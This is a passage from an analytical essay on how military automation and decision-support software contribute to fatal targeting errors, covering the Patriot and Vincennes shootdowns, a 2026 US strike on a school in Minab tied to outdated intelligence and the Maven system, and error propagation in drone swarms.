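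Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day. If officers approve each target because it is lawful, the number of strikes can rise enormously even if every approval is correct. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that an army without such software might still pursue widespread destruction in a bitter urban war. He suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that use decision support systems, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

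## Why tightly coupled systems leave little time to correct an error

A reviewer who spots a wrong identification can stop the strike only if the process pauses long enough for her to act. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the lack of such pauses helps explain why some technologies keep producing disasters even when careful people run them.

Perrow argued that a system with both tight coupling and complex interactions will eventually have a serious accident. Tight coupling makes failures hard to stop, as in the earlier example of a coordinate that goes straight into a weapon. Interactions are complex when parts that seem unrelated can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see, which makes failures hard to foresee. Perrow called such accidents normal, although they may be rare, because they follow from the system's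 design.

Scharre retells Perrow's best-known example, the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that showed its position. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

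Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so a central authority can plan each response and make staff follow the plan. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so each department can deal with its own surprises. In a system with both features, a fault that spreads in seconds requires central control and instant obedience, but a fault that nobody has seen before requires local discretion, because the people closest to it have the best chance of working out what is happening. An organisation cannot demand obedience and discretion from the same person at the same moment. Perrow concluded that better management would reduce accidents in such systems but never prevent them all.

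### High reliability theory and Sagan's test

The rival view, high reliability theory, is based on organisations that have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Its supporters attribute this record to constant training, redundancy (backup equipment and second checks) and a culture in which people report mistakes and defer to whoever knows most. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, they answer Perrow's dilemma by arguing that these organisations centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. Experienced front-line staff may depart from procedure when something goes wrong.

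The two theories differ on redundancy. An independent second check can catch errors that the first misses, but a backup also adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system, and people may take less care because they know it is there.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though the case should have favoured high reliability theory because the military took great care over safety and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In one, in January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, an American early-warning radar base in Greenland. Bombers flew near the base so that, if contact with it was lost, a crew could see whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. A crash onto the base could have cut off contact with both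 the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's normal accident theory explained the record better. He also found that units had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes, which weakened the reporting that high reliability depends on. Still, a supporter of high reliability can count every near miss as a success because something prevented the accident, and a supporter of Perrow can say after any safe decade that the accident has not happened yet. Looking at what stopped a particular error, or failed to stop it, is more informative.

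High reliability theory is also hard to apply to combat because, as Ding points out, much of the military research behind it covered work such as non-combat flying, where commanders could protect safety from competing goals. A crew that expects an attack, by contrast, has to weigh the danger of firing wrongly against the danger of not firing.

### Damage before a person regains control

Scharre uses similar ideas to measure the risk of autonomous systems. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the time it stops behaving as its operator intended and the time a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The overall risk combines damage potential with the probability of failure.

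He compares two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each destroys at most one target, but a Harpy that mistakes civilian radars for military ones has much more time and space to find a civilian radar.

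A reusable drone could do more damage. Suppose a drone with eight missiles makes that mistake and attacks a new civilian radar every five minutes. If an operator has to approve each shot and recognises the error after the first strike, the drone hits one wrong target. If the operator only supervises and needs 12 minutes to notice and intervene, it hits three. If the operator has no contact with the drone, it hits eight, and 50 such drones with the same software could hit 400. Scharre argues that people offer some protection against such mass failures, because thousands of people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

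Scharre says that his comparison assumes the person in the loop has real information and gives more than token approval. A decision support system can have a high damage potential even with a person in the loop. If 1% of 340 daily targets come from an outdated register and every reviewer relies on that register, they will approve about 34 wrong targets in ten days. The error goes uncorrected until someone learns what the strikes hit, no matter how many officers approved them.

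### Tornado ZG710

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and a computer to classify them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber, ZG710, was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, and it appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery queried the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal, and received no reply. The battery crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both of the Tornado's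 crew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors that a Royal Air Force board of inquiry identified. Caplin (2004), the junior minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The table traces the error through five of these factors.

| Fault | How it affected the next step | What could have stopped it |
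|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF set failed, probably through loss of power | The cockpit gave no warning, so the airmen did not know to use the procedure for a failed set | An IFF check with a controller after take-off |
| The classification rule covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | The descending Tornado fitted the rule, and the computer labelled it a missile | A narrower rule based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
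| The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF | The crew had only the encrypted form, Mode 4 | Loading the codes, if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1 |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | The crew reached headquarters only through another battery's radio and lacked a wide view of the airspace | Direct voice and data links |
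| The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | The crew accepted the label | Practice with false alarms, or a short delay |

The machine's classification, IFF and the human operator all failed, but they were less independent of one another than Scharre describes. The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Tornado's IFF fault contributed directly to the false label. The operator then relied on both the label and the same missing reply. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4 would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Mode 1 might not have been an independent backup either, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

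The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Tight coupling left little time for that correction, and the crew had learned to fire before such evidence could arrive. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been a missile.

### The order that launched a missile at a Navy jet

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to loosen the coupling. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's later study of the shootdowns.

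On 2 April, interference between radars created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters saw the track and ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but he did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks that it had searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker and found the aircraft nearby.

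The false track misled the director, and his order had an effect he did not intend. A setting that separated "prepare" from "fire" would have stopped the error at his headquarters. The crew could also have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not ordering this. Hawley called that hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F-18, since they believed they were shooting at a missile.

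The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The battery that shot down the Tornado had been free to fire without the information it needed, so the new rule gave the decision to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and the headquarters might not have time to decide. This was a new form of Perrow's dilemma. The rule did no harm in this case because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept.

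Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that this is a high share of the engagements but a tiny share of the opportunities for error. Sixty batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million per observation, two million observations would produce two such mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 86%.

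### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by military and civilian aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other data and could guide missiles to a target. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds.

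About three minutes after take-off, an operator queried the aircraft and received a reply in an IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting a different code. The reply may have come from a military plane on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator reported the aircraft as an F-14, and it kept that label even though the reply was never received again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued the idea.

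A new query aimed at the aircraft's actual position could have stopped the error here. Five days earlier, the Navy had also sent its ships a flight schedule that listed Flight 655, though the airliner left 27 minutes late.

Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. It reached that distance without answering repeated warnings, but he held his fire because the ship had not detected the kind of radar signals a fighter might emit. The Patriot crew had no such reason to wait.

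When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. It was actually climbing, and his console would have shown this. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he considered reliable. Three other members of the watch agreed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board.

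General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably didn't decide the matter. In his view, Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a possible attacker anyway, and a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser, and the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

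Crowe's argument supports the view that Rogers acted reasonably on what he knew, but accurate reports might still have changed his decision. He had already held his fire once because he lacked confirming evidence, so a report that the aircraft was climbing steadily might have persuaded him to wait again.

Researchers still disagree about why the crew reported a descent. A Navy medical team suggested that people expecting an attack had rejected information that did not fit. Ding describes other explanations. The coordinator may have mistaken the shrinking distance for altitude. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American plane instead of the airliner.

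The investigation does not fully support the account by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin described earlier, in which Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and left that judgment to people. It did give the crew the correct altitude. An instruction to trust the machine less would have addressed the mistake of the Patriot crew, who believed a system that was wrong. It would not have addressed the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who believed colleagues whose reports contradicted the system's correct altitude reading.

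### How the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to fight incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in lower, more crowded airspace, where a wrong identification was more likely. Hawley writes that the Army's 1984 guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its view after the 1991 Gulf War because it was pleased with how the mode had performed against Iraqi Scud missiles. It then cut operators' training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble. A specialist who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

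The operators trained largely through rote drills. Hawley thinks this made them brittle in the same way as the software, because both could handle only the situations they had been prepared for. The officer who commissioned his study described the operators' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, giving an automated weapon to a poorly trained crew in practice makes the weapon fully automatic. Automation bias can thus come from an organisation's choices as well as from a person's habits.

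After 2003, the Army accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught operators to question classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, operators received little more training than before and still changed jobs before becoming expert. Similar errors appeared in tests when events departed from the script. He concluded that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations.

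The Navy gives Aegis crews more ways to control the automation, which Scharre describes in a later book, *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that set how Aegis treats particular kinds of track and when a person must approve a shot. A captain can adapt the rules to the threats nearby. By contrast, Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what the system did, and the rule that matched the Tornado was for missiles that Iraq was not known to have.

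This is a real advantage, but it does not prove that the Navy's practice is safe. On the Vincennes, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over that officer's post. Crist thought this removed a check on the reports reaching Rogers. The change was sensible for a dangerous area, and neither earlier training nor drills had revealed the weakness. Comparing the accident rates of Patriot and Aegis would require knowing how often each system had encountered an ambiguous aircraft in combat.

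### Ding's argument about how software is bought

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories start too late in a weapon's history. They mostly cover how armed forces operate a system after receiving it, but many of the decisions that affect safety come years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributes 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

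The Pentagon has usually bought software through a waterfall process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the software, and operators test it near the end. Ding argues that this process produces accidents because displays may confuse users, developers may fail to anticipate how crews will use the system, and operators may find faults when it is too late or too expensive to fix them.

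In 1991, a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the system less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists already had a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Ding's best evidence about displays comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by comparing altitudes taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that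 the Navy look into adding such a display. Ding notes that the official report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

He makes a similar case about the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its touch-screen controls confused the crew about which station was steering the ship and controlling its engines. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

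For contrast, Ding describes planning software that the US Air Force used to schedule the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The Air Force's own developers had built it in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded it, they made several fixes in 12 hours while liaison officers relayed what users needed.

Ding's argument is strongest where he can name a missing feature and a person who asked for it. His comparison of ways to buy software is weaker. The waterfall process was standard at the Pentagon, so it presumably also produced many systems that had no famous accident. The Kabul software scheduled flights and did not choose targets, and Ding accepts that one successful mission is limited evidence. Frequent updates could also introduce new faults into a weapon if developers do not test each version properly.

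### Which theory fits each accident

The F-18 shootdown gives Perrow's normal accident theory the most support, and Ding also considers it the best fit. Interference between radars led the system to detect a missile that did not exist, and a precaution taken after the previous accident meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Even here, the danger was at least partly foreseeable, since Hawley had warned about automatic mode 11 years earlier. He says that researchers like him are good at predicting what kinds of error a system will produce but poor at predicting when they will occur.

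The speed of events in the Tornado case fits Perrow's theory, but the faults were less surprising than the theory suggests. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and exercises had shown that its IFF performed poorly. The Army's failure to correct either problem in time supports high reliability theory's claim that safety depends on acting on reports of error. Ding's argument helps explain why late corrections were difficult, as he doubts that a more experienced crew would have done much better with so little time and information. The British board's finding about delay weakens his argument, because a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited long enough for the label to change.

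The Vincennes shootdown gives some support to all three theories. The stray IFF reply is the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow described, and the missing altitude indicator supports Ding's theory. But the adviser had the correct altitude on his console and reported the opposite, a failure that, according to high reliability theory, training should prevent. Crowe wrote that it is "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", but he still thought officers should confirm any report that changes the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

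## The Minab school strike as a chain of errors

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and US records still classified the site as an IRGC facility. US intelligence agencies had about nine years to correct this error, far longer than the seven minutes the crew of the Vincennes had to find theirs.

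The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March but had not published the results by late November. Most of the detail comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which contains Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. The officials asked not to be named and said they were limited in what they could share. Several newspapers have repeated their account, but they all rely on the same interviews and so do not corroborate it.

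### What hit the school, and how many people died

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that the strike took place between 10.30 and 11.30 am, during the school week. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and shortly afterwards a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which would mean that the error was in the choice of target and not in the missiles' accuracy.

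Washington has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence for a US strike is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). The officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March the initial inquiry pointed to a US strike and a probable intelligence error, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That month President Trump suggested that Iran might have carried out the strike, because "other nations have Tomahawks" (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026). In July he said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

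The death toll is less certain. The UN mission counts at least 156 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which notes that there is no final count. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers, said in March that the attack killed at least 175 people. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among the dead.

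### A record that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US armed forces, had labelled the school building a legitimate target because the site was once part of the naval base. Just Security, a legal affairs website, dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. According to Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images, builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. This is the best-documented part of the chain because anyone can buy such images and examine them.

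Anonymous officials said that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used in targeting. The remarks could therefore have stayed in the analyst's system for seven years without reaching anyone who was choosing targets.

A link between the two systems might have saved the school, depending on what the analyst wrote. A remark that the building had become a school would probably have stopped the strike, but one that mentioned only new walls might just have prompted a closer look, which someone would still have needed time to take.

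Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) describes an earlier, different account of the failure. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that analysts had missed subtle but important changes in satellite images. Those changes included a painted playground and a soccer pitch, which do not seem subtle. Both accounts can be true if one analyst saw the changes in 2019 and the people who prepared the target in 2026 did not.

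Bloomberg's sources listed outdated imagery among the causes. If those people used a picture taken before the walls were built, it would have supported the old label, and even a careful specialist would have found little in it to question. A picture from 2018 or later would have shown a school to anyone who examined it. Checking the picture again would therefore help only if it was recent enough, and otherwise a newer picture would be needed.

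Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*, which summarises the New York Times's reporting from March, says that the DIA passed the old label to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign. At the time, investigators did not fully understand how the bad information had been transmitted. They were also examining the role of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the military.

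The school in Minab may not have been the only target with outdated intelligence. After a CNN report, Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, said that the intelligence on many of the war's targets was more than a decade old and called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable", as Common Dreams reports. If he is right about the intelligence, the problem was general, and other sites may also have changed use without anyone noticing.

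### Fewer reviewers and less time

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm. He cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review had become routine, though it was not mandatory.

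No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Because of that decision, even a team of ten might have missed the school. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions. It would have had a reasonable chance of doing so, because someone mapping nearby schools and homes starts from a different question than someone confirming that a site is a naval base, and may use different sources to answer it.

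Reviewers would still have had little time. The administration wanted an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the war left only days to assess and approve those targets. If "days" meant three 12-hour days, ten reviewers splitting 1,000 targets could have spent about 22 minutes on each, and a single reviewer about two minutes.

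The site entered the Maven Smart System still classified as military, alongside other potential targets, and was among the targets recommended for the first day. The usual process for a strike involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match them with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military label stayed high as the site passed through these stages.

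This looks like a common-cause error, since one outdated record could mislead several reviewers at once. A lawyer who doesn't know the building is a school can correctly advise that a force may attack an enemy naval base. The commander then sees that an analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer have all approved the target, and may trust it more than the evidence justifies.

### What the staff expected of Maven

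The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to an understanding of such tools that differs from the contract.

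According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed that its software was at fault.

Palantir's statement is compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg. Maven could have worked exactly as its contract required while officers relied on a check that it did not perform. If so, the software did not malfunction, and the fault lay in what Centcom's staff believed about it. Palantir may still have contributed to that belief. Several former senior officers now work for the company, and some of its staff work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so people on hand could have explained what it did not do.

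After the strike, Palantir built tools into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that some checking of this kind was feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault in February. It is unclear how well the tools work, since "some anomalies" could mean most of the stale records or a small share of them. A tool that compares an old label with an equally old picture will also find no conflict.

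### Whether Maven proposed the school

Press reports differ on how large a role software played in choosing the targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times writes that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares Maven to a food delivery app that suggests places to hit, although the article's sources blame people for the error.

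Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March, however, that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of human error probably had. The newspaper also reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not directly create targets.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "propose", which can mean finding a new target, such as a suspicious building in an image, or recommending which sites on an existing list to hit first. The published accounts give no sign that Maven found a new target at Minab, where the DIA had applied the label long before. Bloomberg's account better fits the second meaning, since staff entered the site into the software, which returned it as a target for day one. How much the software's ranking contributed is uncertain, because the planners had already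 given the IRGC's navy a high priority.

The ranking could have mattered even if people assigned the label. The strike came on the first morning of the war, while the children were in class. If the site had been lower on the list, the staff would have had more days to check it, and the school might have closed by then because of the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that AI helps his staff process large amounts of information quickly, and that people have the final authority over what to strike and when. None of the reporting contradicts him. His statement rules out the possibility that a machine attacked the school by itself, but leaves open how much the people who approved the strike had checked.

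### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks when it struck the Minab school. It said the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no evidence of military use, and found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the same crime in a strike that day on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. Centcom denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

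The UN mission found recklessness, which goes beyond a careless failure to verify because it means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

Recklessness depends on that awareness. Officers who sincerely trusted a false record may have been careless, but it is harder to say that they knew of the danger. The case for recklessness is stronger against senior leaders, who could have known that many files were old and who had chosen both the pace of operations and the size of the civilian-harm teams.

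According to Reuters, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead described a building that was on the list because of its old classification. The two could be connected, since staff who already believed that the building belonged to the IRGC would have found a report of a commander there more credible. If that report was the main reason for the strike, however, correcting the database might not have prevented it.

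Neither group of sources can settle this alone. Sara Hossain, who chairs the mission, told the UN Human Rights Council that her investigators had no access to Iran and that their findings captured only part of what had happened. Her statement, in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), mentions interviews with 73 witnesses, but these were for the whole report, which also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had inside knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry, but nobody can check what they said against its text.

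The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. These replies do not address whether anyone took the feasible steps to verify what the building was. The mission's report is not binding, though prosecutors could use its findings in an international court.

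Publishing the Pentagon's inquiry would answer many of these questions. The officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline by continuing to describe the inquiry as unfinished. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as officially unexplained.

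### The same record without AI

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that his staff had used a flawed method to locate the arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted this explanation.

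An all-human staff at Centcom would have started with the same old classification of the Minab site. The 2019 remarks would still have been in a separate system, and Hegseth's cuts would still have removed the reviewers. The software plausibly changed how fast the staff worked, how many sites they could attack and how sure they were.

| Link in the chain | With an all-human staff | What Maven may have changed |
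|---|---|---|
| Old military label | The same | Nothing |
| 2019 remarks in a separate system | The same | Nothing, though software that combines sources might have displayed them |
| Civilian-harm review | The same cuts | Nothing directly |
| Preparing the target list | Hours | Minutes |
| Targets on the first day | Far fewer, on CSIS's estimate | More than 1,000 |
| No warning about the record | No automatic check to rely on | Some staff may have taken it as reassurance |

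Speed is the best documented of the three changes. With Maven, staff did work on target lists in several minutes that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The work included assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation, but not necessarily verifying what each building was. Someone who spends hours with the files may notice an oddity by accident, and automation removes that chance. The staff could have used the saved hours to order new pictures, but the order for a massive first day appears to have left them little time to spare.

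Scale is harder to separate from politics, because the administration demanded the assault and the software made it easier to carry out. CSIS claims that US forces hit ten times as many targets as had been possible before, which implies that they could have hit about 100 on the first day without Maven. If 1% of the records were badly out of date and nobody caught any of them, a force would make ten such mistakes in a day when hitting 1,000 targets and one when hitting 100. With 600 staff hours, reviewers could also spend six hours on each of 100 targets but only 36 minutes on each of 1,000.

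The school would not necessarily have had a 90% chance of escaping, because planners would have picked the 100 targets they cared about most, and they cared a great deal about the IRGC's navy. A smaller force of targeteers might still have listed this compound, checked it against the same database and attacked it on the same morning.

The effect on confidence depends on how people interpreted the absence of a warning from Maven. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are out of date. If the software catches 80% of them and raises no false alarms, it flags 40 and leaves ten bad records among the other 960, or about 1%. If it does not check for stale data, it flags nothing and the rate stays at 5%. An officer could see no warning beside the school in either case. If she believes the software checks for stale data when it does not, she underestimates the chance that the school's record is out of date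 by a factor of about five.

These numbers are invented, and the officials did not say how many people at Centcom held this belief or whether any of them handled the Minab file. But the belief is the only link in the chain that an all-human staff would have lacked. An officer working from a paper list may trust it too much, but she has no reason to think it has been checked automatically.

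## When autonomous systems react to one another

At Minab, a false record misled the people who relied on it. Errors can also arise or grow when machines interact, even if each machine follows its instructions correctly. Drones in the same force that share a picture of the battlefield can all adopt the same wrong track, and a single operator may be supervising too many of them to notice. When two forces oppose each other, each side's systems can react to the other side's moves faster than commanders can confer.

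### One wrong track in a shared picture

Military planners expect autonomous weapons to operate in swarms of hundreds or even thousands, with networked sensors, and to coordinate their movements without waiting for a person. Burgess Laird of the American research organisation RAND describes these plans in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Sharing sensor data lets a drone behind a hill respond to something only another drone can see, but it also spreads one drone's mistakes to the others.

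Take a drone that sees a fuel lorry and reports a possible missile launcher. The software starts with a 10% probability that a vehicle in this area is a launcher, and a real launcher is four times as likely as a lorry to produce such a report. After the report, the probability is

(0.10 × 4) ÷ (0.10 × 4 + 0.90) ≈ 0.31

Four other drones receive the report, add the launcher to their maps and broadcast those maps. If the software treats the five reports as separate sightings, it applies the factor of four five times and the probability rises above 99%, even though only one drone has seen the vehicle.

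Each program worked as designed, passing on its information and raising its confidence when another drone's report matched. The same error could occur even if the drones ran different software from different manufacturers, unlike the 50 identical drones in the earlier example. If each report carried a label identifying the drone that made the original observation, the software could avoid counting the same observation twice. The probability would then stay at 31%, low enough to justify another look, and a drone that viewed the lorry from the other side might correct the mistake for the whole swarm.

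### One operator and twenty drones

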